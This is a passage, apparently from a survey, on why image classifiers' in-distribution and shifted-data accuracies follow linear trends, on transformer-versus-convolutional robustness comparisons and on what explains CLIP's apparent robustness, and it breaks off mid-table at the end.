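A line should also fail when the shift changes the data's covariance, meaning the pattern of variation across directions. Miller and colleagues simulated data with 490 noisy directions (variance 0.5) and ten quiet ones (variance 0.005), and added noise with variance 0.125 in every direction. This raises the variance by a quarter in the noisy directions but makes it 26 times as large in the quiet ones. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy scores 87% after the shift if it relies only on noisy directions, but 60% if it relies only on quiet ones. No curve fitted to ID accuracy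 can separate these two classifiers, because their ID accuracy is the same.

Photographs also vary much more in broad areas of light and dark than in fine grain, because neighboring pixels usually have similar colors. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, which adds as much fine grain as broad pattern. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the R-squared of the line was 0.44. When they added noise of similar strength with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.93.

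This experiment is the best evidence for the Gaussian model, because the model implied the result and the two kinds of noise differed mainly in covariance. But it covers only one dataset, and 0.93 is still well below the 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2. Covariance may not explain other weak trends, such as the one for tumor slides from a new hospital.

The covariance example also helps explain an apparent conflict between two findings. D'Amour and colleagues reported that models with the same ID accuracy can differ widely under shift. Miller and colleagues see no contradiction, since both teams found that ID accuracy and accuracy under shift were tightly related on some shifts and loosely related on others.

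A model can also move off a probit line trivially, by guessing at random on some inputs. If the model with 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy from the two-class example guesses on half of its inputs, its accuracies fall to 72.5% and 68.8%. The line predicts 66.2% OOD accuracy for a model with 72.5% ID accuracy, so the guessing model has an effective robustness of about +2.5 points, although it is much worse than the original on both test sets. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing any good model with random guesses has this effect.

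### Pretraining and the wildlife photos

Pretraining means training a model on other data before training it on the task's own data. In the Gaussian model, pretraining data can carry information about the shift direction, and the classifier's weights are then no longer independent of that direction. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. OOD accuracy rose, ID accuracy fell, and the classifiers roughly followed a new line for each amount of extra data.

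Pretraining on ImageNet did not have this effect on every real task. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further) on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images became more accurate on both test sets but stayed on the usual line. On the wildlife photos, fine-tuned networks followed a different line from networks trained only on those photos. (On CIFAR-10, ImageNet models used with no fine-tuning at all also left the usual line.)

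The wildlife task is to identify the animal in a photo from an automatic camera. The training photos came from 243 cameras and the OOD photos from 48 others, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. Miller and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet prepares a network for new camera positions because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints. It would help less with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above. They did not test this idea.

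The wildlife scores are also imprecise, because many species have ten or fewer test photos and the score, macro F1, weights rare and common species equally. Among networks trained only on the wildlife photos without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), all but one had error bars that reached the fitted line. The R-squared of 0.536 may therefore reflect measurement error more than real differences between models. Weight decay also complicates the comparison, because fine-tuned networks that used it tended to lie above the line for those that did not. The networks that scored best on both test sets did not use weight decay.

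The choice of ID test photos also affected the pattern. In an earlier version of the dataset, some ID test photos came from the same burst of shots as training photos. Fine-tuned networks then had similarly high ID scores but very different OOD scores, so their points formed a nearly vertical band. A few training settings also differed, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the overlap was the main cause. When test photos are near-copies of training photos, good and mediocre models get similar ID scores, so controlling for ID score achieves little.

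### Models that fail on the same images

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start from the models' errors and don't assume that the data are Gaussian. They measure how often a less accurate model is right and a more accurate one wrong on the same input, and call this the dominance probability. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made independent errors, it would be 14% (0.7 × 0.2). Among 66 ImageNet models, the dominance probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs, so stronger models mostly get right what weaker ones do.

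The reason models fall on a line is easiest to see when the dominance probability is zero. In that case, three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% are all right on the same 60% of the images, only the better two are right on another 10%, and only the best is right on a further 10%. If these shares become 50%, 8% and 8% on a shifted test set, the models score 50%, 58% and 66%. Plotted against ID accuracy, these scores fall exactly on a line because the two smaller groups shrank in the same proportion.

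If the groups change in different proportions, the line bends. Mania and Sra give an example in which the shares become 50%, 40% and 0%, so the models score 50%, 90% and 90%. They therefore add a second condition that limits how much the shift may change the size of each group. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, groups shrank by at most 31% and grew by at most 38%, apart from small fixed allowances. For the three models above, these limits keep the middle one within 5.5 points of the line through the other two.

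The second condition alone is not enough either. If the three models made independent errors, the same limits would allow scores of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, with the middle model 16 points off the line.

Models fall closer to a line than the proof guarantees. With dominance probabilities of up to 5%, the proof allows the three models to lie as much as 4.2 points from the best line, while no ImageNet model was more than about 1 point from the measured probit curve. The guarantee is weak for CIFAR-10, where some small groups more than doubled in size, yet the CIFAR-10 models still lie very close to a line. Mania and Sra also do not know whether models make similar errors because of the training data, the types of model or something else.

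Their account implies that an effectively robust model should either make unusual errors or reveal a larger shift than other models. Andreassen and colleagues tested this on networks pretrained on Google's JFT images and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Partway through fine-tuning, the networks lay above the line and had unusually high dominance probabilities, while the condition on the size of the shift still held. One network correctly classified 237 of the images that every ordinary model got wrong, or about 10% of them.

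By the end of fine-tuning, that network had lost its advantage on ImageNet-V2 and its errors resembled those of ordinary models. But a fine-tuned CLIP model still made unusual errors even though it had almost no effective robustness. When the shift is small, a model may need to make unusual errors to leave the line, but making them does not guarantee that it will.

### Which explanations have lasted

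The idea that lines appear when a shift mainly rescales the data also appears in later theoretical work. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) studied linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. For classification, they proved that OOD error increases with ID error under certain shifts, and for some changes of scale they derived a relation very close to the probit line.

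In regression, where models predict numbers instead of classes, researchers have traced straight lines to a different cause, a change in the set of directions in which the data vary. The lines for different tasks may therefore have different origins. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) also derives a straight line and its slope for regression models with many random features.

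These proofs hold the features fixed, but a deep network learns its own. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for the rescaling in the features that feed a deep network's final linear classifier. They used CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, one of the shifts where the line normally fails. In ordinary networks, the class means before and after the shift had a cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 means the same direction, and the covariances had a similarity of 0.75.

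Kim and colleagues then adjusted the networks' internal normalization to the noisy images, without using labels. Both similarities rose to 0.97 or more, and the R-squared of the accuracy line rose from below 0.4 to 0.99. The Gaussian model predicted a slope of 0.751 from the changes in scale, and the measured slope was 0.758. The agreement was looser for copies saved during training, with a predicted slope of 0.782 and a measured slope of 0.838. Kim and colleagues do not claim a full proof, but their result suggests that the Gaussian conditions matter in a network's features as well as in the image pixels.

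The similarity of models' errors is also still part of the explanation. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which two neural networks give the same answer often follows a line too, with nearly the same slope and offset as the accuracy line. This match appears to be specific to neural networks, while the accuracy line also includes nearest neighbors and random forests. Whatever makes networks agree in this way is therefore unlikely to fully explain the accuracy line.

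Neither explanation implies that models will fall on a line under every shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced negative correlations by training models to memorize wrong labels. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their theory to predict which real shifts will produce a line, so researchers have to test enough ordinary models on each new shift to find out.

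## Vision transformers against convolutional networks

Vision transformers became competitive with convolutional networks on ImageNet in 2020, and within a year several teams reported that transformers were also more robust. A convolutional network combines neighboring pixels through small filters, so information spreads across the image gradually. A transformer cuts the image into patches, and its self-attention layers let each patch use information from every other patch.

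Shao and colleagues reported that convolutions could weaken a network's resistance to adversarial attacks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers with enough pre-training were more robust to image corruptions and misleading textures. Paul and Chen attributed part of transformers' robustness to self-attention.

The models in these early comparisons often differed in much more than architecture, as both Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, and Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, pointed out:

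- Size: a common pairing was ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, against the transformer ViT-B, with about 86 million.
- Training data: one study compared transformers pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection with convolutional networks trained from scratch on the usual ImageNet.
- Augmentation: transformers usually learned from heavily altered images, while the standard ResNet recipe used none of these alterations.
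- Schedule: 300 epochs is standard for the transformer DeiT, and 100 for ResNet.
- ID accuracy: with their usual recipes, the small transformer DeiT-S reaches 79.9% on ImageNet and ResNet-50 reaches 76.9%.

### Equal accuracy under attack

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, using the standard recipe for ResNet-50 and keeping DeiT-S's AdamW optimizer and its mixup, CutMix and RandAugment augmentations. ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy on ImageNet and DeiT-S reached 76.8%, so their robustness can be compared directly, without a fitted trend to adjust for accuracy.

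Without adversarial training, DeiT-S was slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 under a very weak attack (22.1% against 17.8%), but both models fell to 0% at the standard strength of 4/255 of the pixel range. After adversarial training, DeiT-S scored 40.3% under a 100-step attack and ResNet-50 scored 32.3%. Bai and colleagues then changed only ResNet-50's activation function, from ReLU to GELU, the smoother function that transformers use, and its score rose to 40.3%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, the modified ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both scored 35.5%.

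Bai and colleagues describe the experiment as giving the convolutional network the transformers' training recipe, but the GELU activation function was the only part that helped. AdamW made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse, and strong augmentation made it unstable. The experiment shows that a convolutional network can match DeiT-S under this attack without self-attention. It doesn't show that training explains the original gap, because an activation function is arguably part of the architecture.

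The training recipe did explain the gap for a different attack, which covers up to 10% of an image with textured patches. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its score to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment as well raised it to 52.4%. CutMix trains a network on images partly covered by pasted patches, which resemble the images in this attack.

### A smaller gap on shifted images

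Bai and colleagues also tested the models on three distribution shifts. ImageNet-A contains difficult natural photographs, ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, and Stylized-ImageNet changes textures but keeps shapes. The ImageNet-C column gives an error score, so lower is better.

| Model and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
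| ResNet-50, standard, 100 epochs | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe, 100 epochs | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found, 100 epochs | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S, 100 epochs | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50, 300 epochs | 78.1% | 8.8% | 50.3 | 9.5% |
| ResNet-101, 300 epochs | 80.2% | 17.6% | 45.8 | 11.9% |
| DeiT-S, 300 epochs | 79.9% | 19.2% | 42.8 | 15.1% |

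The best recipe for ResNet-50 kept its usual optimizer but added mixup, RandAugment and a smoother learning-rate schedule. It closed about a third of the gap with DeiT-S on ImageNet-A and more than half on the other two test sets, even though it lowered ResNet-50's in-distribution accuracy by about a point. DeiT-S remained ahead on all three sets, and Bai and colleagues concluded that training differences had only subtle effects, but these reductions suggest a larger role.

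The 300-epoch results show how much the choice of control matters. DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, but it was also 1.8 points more accurate on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues considered this comparison unfair, so they compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which has slightly higher ID accuracy than DeiT-S but twice as many parameters. The gap shrank to 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, but only from 5.6 to 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet.

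ImageNet-A is also biased against ResNet-50, since it consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The results on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet are therefore better evidence of a real advantage for DeiT-S.

To find the cause of DeiT-S's advantage, Bai and colleagues trained each model to imitate the other's outputs. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 reached only 5.2% with DeiT-S as its teacher, while DeiT-S reached 10.9% with ResNet-50 as its teacher, far above the teacher's own 4.5%. A hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers also beat ResNet-50, by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet. Bai and colleagues credited the self-attention-like architecture. Both experiments suggest that architecture is the cause, but DeiT-S differs from ResNet-50 in several ways besides self-attention.

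### Robust networks without self-attention

Two members of the same team later helped test those other differences. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained purely convolutional networks with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and kept the amount of computation close to that of DeiT-S. The recipe is unlikely to have favored the convolutional networks, because its designers developed it for transformers.

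Wang and colleagues tested a modified ResNet that nearly matched DeiT-S on ImageNet (79.7% against 79.8%) but scored only 10.6% on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 16.2% for DeiT-S. They then changed its first layer to cut the image into 16-pixel patches, as a transformer does. Its accuracy rose to 17.0% on Stylized-ImageNet and from 29.1% to 32.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Its ImageNet accuracy fell to 78.5%, so higher in-distribution accuracy cannot explain the gains.

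Wang and colleagues also enlarged the filters and removed some activation and normalization layers. With all three changes, a convolutional network beat DeiT-S by 2.4 points on Stylized-ImageNet, 4.0 on ImageNet-R and 3.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, and had a slightly lower error on ImageNet-C. They judged each change by its results on these same test sets, so the final margins may be somewhat inflated. Even so, a network can match DeiT-S on these shifts without self-attention.

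### No clear winner among newer models

Pinto and colleagues criticized Bai and colleagues for weakening DeiT-S by cutting its training to 100 epochs and removing some of the regularization that limits overfitting. They instead used finished models from each family, without changing the training recipes. Their most important addition was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses many design choices from transformers but has no self-attention. Most of their comparisons used models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

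| Model | Family | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 86.3% | 76.8% | 64.6% | 58.2% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.8% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 59.5% | 48.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 85.5% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84.7% | 74.7% | 59.6% | 49.7% | 45.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 84.4% | 74.3% | 61.5% | 47.1% | 46.0% |

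ConvNeXt-L (196 million parameters) and Swin-L (195 million) are nearly tied. ConvNeXt-B leads Swin-B everywhere, but it also has higher ID accuracy. Pinto and colleagues did not correct for this, so the table is better evidence against a general transformer advantage than for a convolutional one. They also found no consistent winner in how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy or identified their mistakes.

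Pre-training made a larger difference than the choice between these two families. ConvNeXt-B scored 83.7% on ImageNet and 51.7% on ImageNet-R without pre-training on ImageNet-21k. Pre-training raised its accuracy by 1.8 points on ImageNet and 10.7 points on ImageNet-R.

Pinto and colleagues also tested whether self-attention helps a model avoid spurious features. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph so that either part alone revealed the label. After training the models, they replaced either the digit or the photograph with a random one. Replacing the photograph barely affected any model, but replacing the digit reduced nearly all of them to about 48% accuracy, close to chance. ViT-L/16 did slightly better, at 53%. The transformers relied on the digit, the easier clue, just as the convolutional networks did.

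The two teams' measurements are compatible, because DeiT-S can be more robust than a ResNet of equal ID accuracy while a newer convolutional network is as robust as a newer transformer. The teams disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues reproduced the robustness advantage without self-attention, which supports Pinto and colleagues' conclusion. The criticism about weakening DeiT-S applies to the 100-epoch comparison but not to the 300-epoch one, in which DeiT-S was trained with its full recipe and was still more robust than ResNet-101.

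### The ranking depends on the attack

The tie that Bai and colleagues found under attack is also limited, because they trained and tested their models against attacks that restrict the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Other attacks restrict the total change across the image, measured by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

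Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, retested the two models from Bai and colleagues against all three types of attack. They also trained larger models from both families, each with a convolutional stem (a short stack of convolutions that processes the image first). All four models in the table were adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks only.

| Model | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
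|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues | 67.4% | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| DeiT-S from Bai and colleagues | 66.6% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The first pair is nearly tied under the attack used in training, but DeiT-S is far ahead under the other two attacks. The models in the second pair have similar sizes, training lengths and ID accuracies. ConvNeXt-B leads by 1.5 points under ℓ∞, while ViT-B leads by 7.2 under ℓ2 and 8.7 under ℓ1. Singh and colleagues used 5,000 images, which gives each of these scores a standard error of up to 0.7 points. The ℓ∞ lead could be partly chance, but ViT-B's leads are much too large to be explained that way.

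The stem alone can affect robustness as much as the model family. Adding the stem to a small ConvNeXt and training it from scratch raised accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% under ℓ2 perturbations and from 8.8% to 18.6% under ℓ1 perturbations. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed (64.0% and 64.2%). Wang and colleagues found that cutting the image directly into large patches helped under natural and stylistic shifts, so the best first layer may depend on the type of perturbation or shift.

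### State-space vision models

Recent comparisons include a third family, state-space vision models. These models read image patches in sequence and update a running summary, while a transformer's self-attention compares every patch with every other. Many state-space vision models adapt Mamba, a design first used for language.

*CNS-Bench* compares VMamba with four other models on generated images with 14 shifts in style or weather. The five models had the same training data and similar numbers of parameters, but different training recipes. Relative error measures how much a model's errors increase under the shifts, and absolute error counts all errors on the shifted images. Both are fractions of AlexNet's result, and lower is better.

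| Model | Family | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | State-space | 0.574 | 0.371 |
| DeiT3-B | Transformer | 0.610 | 0.396 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 0.686 | 0.359 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 0.790 | 0.498 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.926 | 0.569 |

The benchmark's team concluded from the relative errors that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. This broad claim rests on one state-space model, VMamba, and ConvNeXt-B made fewer errors on the shifted images. Relative error also has the same weakness as the raw drop in accuracy. The training recipe seems to matter more than the model family here. DeiT3-B and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same architecture but different recipes, and their relative errors differ by 0.316, while those of VMamba and DeiT3-B differ by only 0.036.

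Two other comparisons differ on which family is ahead. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) pre-trained all its models with DINO, which learns from images without labels. The standard transformer was the most accurate on variants of ImageNet, and Mamba came second. *CLIMP* (2026) used Mamba in models trained the same way as CLIP. The best Mamba version beat the strongest transformer by 2.0 points in average accuracy under shift, but the transformer led by 1 to 2 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The Mamba versions were also better at matching images with captions, so their higher average may partly reflect better models overall. These results do not establish a robustness advantage for state-space models.

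### How matching goes wrong

Researchers can match two families' accuracy by weakening the stronger one, either by stopping its training early or by giving it less data. Bai and colleagues lowered DeiT-S to ResNet-50's accuracy partly by shortening its training. This does little harm to the comparison when training length only moves models along the baseline trend, as Miller and colleagues found for several model types on CIFAR-10. It can mislead when robustness itself changes during training, as it does for some pre-trained models during fine-tuning. Researchers can instead strengthen the weaker family, as Bai and colleagues did by switching to ResNet-101, but then the models differ in size.

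Using the same training recipe for both families can also be unfair, because a recipe tuned for one may work poorly for the other. When Bai and colleagues gave DeiT-S the convolutional recipe for adversarial training, its accuracy fell by 6.6 points on unaltered images and by 8.4 under attack. It is fairer to spend equal effort tuning each family's recipe, and to choose the recipes without looking at the shifted test sets.

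Some comparisons are described as matched but are not. Rahman and Lee (2023), in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, describe a unified training setup for 58 models but used ready-made weights for most of them. They trained only 4 of their 29 convolutional networks themselves, and ImageNet accuracy across the 29 ranged from 59.9% to 87.8%.

Two model families cannot be matched on accuracy if their accuracy ranges do not overlap. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. The convolutional networks scored 83% to 90% on unaltered images, while the transformers scored 72% to 81%. PVTv2, a transformer, was 30 points more accurate than ResNet under an ℓ1 attack (46.1% against 15.9%) but 12 points less accurate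 on unaltered images (76.0% against 87.9%).

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues happens to provide a closer match in ID accuracy. Reducing PVTv2's patch size from 4 pixels to 1 raised its ID accuracy to 87.5% but lowered its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack to 24.8%, which cut its lead over ResNet from 30 points to 9. Changing the patch size also changes the architecture, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ID accuracy, but it shows how misleading the original comparison could be.

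Regression to the mean can distort a comparison even when two families do overlap. A test set is a finite sample, so every measured accuracy contains some luck. For a true accuracy p and n independent test images, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of measured accuracy is 0.18 points with 50,000 images and 1.3 points with 1,000. Suppose true accuracy averages 78% in one model family and 82% in another, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points in each. A researcher picks a model from each family that scored 80% on the same 1,000 images. The model from the weaker family probably scored above its true accuracy, and the other probably scored below. About half of the variation in measured scores within each family is chance, so each model's expected true accuracy is about halfway between its score and its family's average, which gives 79% and 81%.

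On a new test set, the model from the stronger family will tend to do better even if the shift affects both families equally, and the researcher could mistake this 2-point difference for robustness. With 50,000 images, the expected difference would be less than 0.1 points, so chance variation in the ImageNet scores cannot explain the gaps that Bai and colleagues found. It could matter, however, in studies that use small test sets to pick matching models. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the models with one set of in-distribution images and checking that their accuracies still match on another.

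## CLIP and the choice of the in-distribution test set

CLIP is a family of image models that OpenAI introduced in 2021. The models learn from images paired with captions, and OpenAI reported that they had much greater effective robustness than earlier models. Researchers later traced the advantage to CLIP's training data and questioned whether ImageNet is the right ID test set for models trained on other images. When researchers added a second ID test set, most of the advantage disappeared.

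### The 2021 claim

A CLIP model has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. This objective is called a contrastive loss. The first CLIP models were trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

A trained CLIP model can classify images without using labeled data from the task, which is called zero-shot classification. For ImageNet, a user writes a caption for each of the 1,000 classes, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and the model picks the class whose caption is closest to the image.

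*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP also exceeds the baseline trend. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists accuracies of 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNet-V2 for one of OpenAI's models. The trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 50.4% on ImageNet-V2 for that ImageNet accuracy, so the model is more than 5 points above it.

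The gap is much larger on sketches. The same CLIP model scores 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that an ordinary model would score about 14%, even with a higher ImageNet accuracy of 68%.

### Separating data from language

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet models in several ways. Its developers had already found that architecture and model size did not affect its effective robustness. Fang and colleagues examined five other possible causes of that robustness: the number of training images, the source of those images, the captions in training, the captions in zero-shot classification, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the number of images because earlier results showed that training on random fractions of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness.

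To test the effect of training on captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images from the photo site Flickr to create ImageNet-Captions. They then trained two models with the same image network, a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the class labels.

Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, far below OpenAI's CLIP models. A model trained on the fullest captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNet-V2, where the trend of Andreassen and colleagues predicts 23.0%. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

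The next experiment removed the text network from a model that did show effective robustness. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photos, lie above the ImageNet trend. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the photos alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photos whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label.

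This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photos. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. The labels still came from captions, but simple word matching had replaced the text network.

Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred combinations of caption wordings for zero-shot classification. Some raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing the model's predictions with random guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet images without captions produced little or no effective robustness. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images.

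These experiments used fairly weak models, mostly with ImageNet accuracies of 30% to 50%, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. But a model trained without captions supports the same conclusion. Andreassen and colleagues applied a network trained on Google's labeled JFT images to ImageNet by matching the two sets of class names. It had about as much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as the best zero-shot CLIP model, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower.

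### Two ID test sets, two verdicts

Neither the JFT network nor CLIP was trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet was not strictly an in-distribution (ID) test set for them. Shi and colleagues tested whether this affects the conclusion about robustness. They held out 22,550 YFCC photos from 451 classes, labeled from their tags, as a second ID test set. They compared 36 ImageNet models with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set.

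When they plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models' line was above the ImageNet models' line, except at very low accuracies. When they plotted it against YFCC accuracy instead, the ImageNet models' line was mostly above. Each group looked more robust when the ID test set did not match its training data, because the mismatch lowers a model's ID accuracy and therefore the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for it.

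Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both ID test sets:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on ID test set 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on ID test set 2) + b

Multi-ID effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus this prediction. The fit is now a plane instead of a line.

Suppose a model trained on ImageNet scores 70% on ImageNet and 40% on YFCC, a model trained on YFCC scores 40% on ImageNet and 70% on YFCC, and both score 50% on a shifted test set. The YFCC model looks more robust if we control only for ImageNet accuracy, because it reaches the same OOD accuracy with a lower ImageNet accuracy. The ImageNet model looks more robust if we control only for YFCC accuracy. A plane that predicts OOD accuracy from both test accuracies, weighted equally, gives the same prediction for both models, so neither is more robust than the other.

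Fitting such a plane requires models with many combinations of the two accuracies. Shi and colleagues obtained them by training models on fractions of each dataset and on mixtures of both. They repeated the comparison with LAION, a much larger collection of captioned web images, training on a sample of 15 million images and testing on 20,400 held-out images.

### How much of the advantage disappears

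The table shows average effective robustness in points. The LAION and YFCC results are averages over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The single ID test set is ImageNet in the first four rows and CIFAR-10 in the last two.

| Comparison | Models | One ID test set | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
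| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, tested on CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNet | +3.91 | +0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, tested on CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10 | −1.65 | −0.76 |

Shi and colleagues fitted each trend to all the models in the comparison, while Taori and colleagues used only standard ImageNet models. Fitting to all the models pulls the overall average toward zero, so the difference between groups is more informative than either group's own value. The difference falls from 11.0 points to almost nothing between LAION and ImageNet models, and from 4.2 points to 0.7 between YFCC and ImageNet models.

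The problem also arises without captions, as the CIFAR-10 comparison shows. Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet models used on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning lay above the usual line. Shi and colleagues matched ImageNet classes to the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found the same apparent advantage. It nearly disappeared when they also controlled for ImageNet accuracy.

Using the second test set also makes the predictions much more accurate. In the LAION comparison, R-squared on ImageNet-R rose from 0.216 to 0.982, and the average prediction error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. Even an uninformative predictor would improve the fit a little, but not by this much with 107 models.

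A harder test is to predict the accuracy of models that were not used in the fit. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models that others had trained on all of LAION-400M. The average effective robustness of these models fell from 22.6 points with one ID test set to 1.3 with two. The 1.3-point average combines 7.5 points on ImageNet-R with values between −1.4 and +0.4 on the other three sets, so some advantage on ImageNet-R may be real.

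The zero for the original LAION models is also an average of results that differ by test set. The models were 1.8 points above the prediction on ObjectNet and 1.1 points below it on ImageNet-Sketch.

The results do not undermine Fang and colleagues' finding about captions. Both kinds of model in the ImageNet-Captions experiment learned from the same images, so ImageNet was an equally suitable ID test set for both. However, the results change the interpretation of the comparison between datasets. Fang and colleagues found that YFCC produced more robust models than ImageNet, and Shi and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the choice of ID test set.

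### Drawings in the training data

CLIP's largest apparent advantages were on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Its training data, like that of the models trained on Instagram images, may have contained many drawings, paintings and other renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023 by removing training images that closely resembled the test images. They started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely. The remaining images were then no more similar to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet's training images are.

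The procedure removed 8.3 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2% before the removal, and its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. An ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But removing close matches to the test sketches left many other drawings in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the images after close matches to all six test sets were removed in a similar way. A model could use these renditions to learn what sketches look like and use photographs to learn the objects.

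The 2024 study therefore removed renditions. The team labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions. They kept only images that the classifier was very likely to be right in calling natural, which left 57 million. They then trained CLIP models of the same design on this natural set, on a random LAION sample of the same size, and on a mixture in which 13 million renditions replaced natural images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets after images of the wrong type were removed.

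| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
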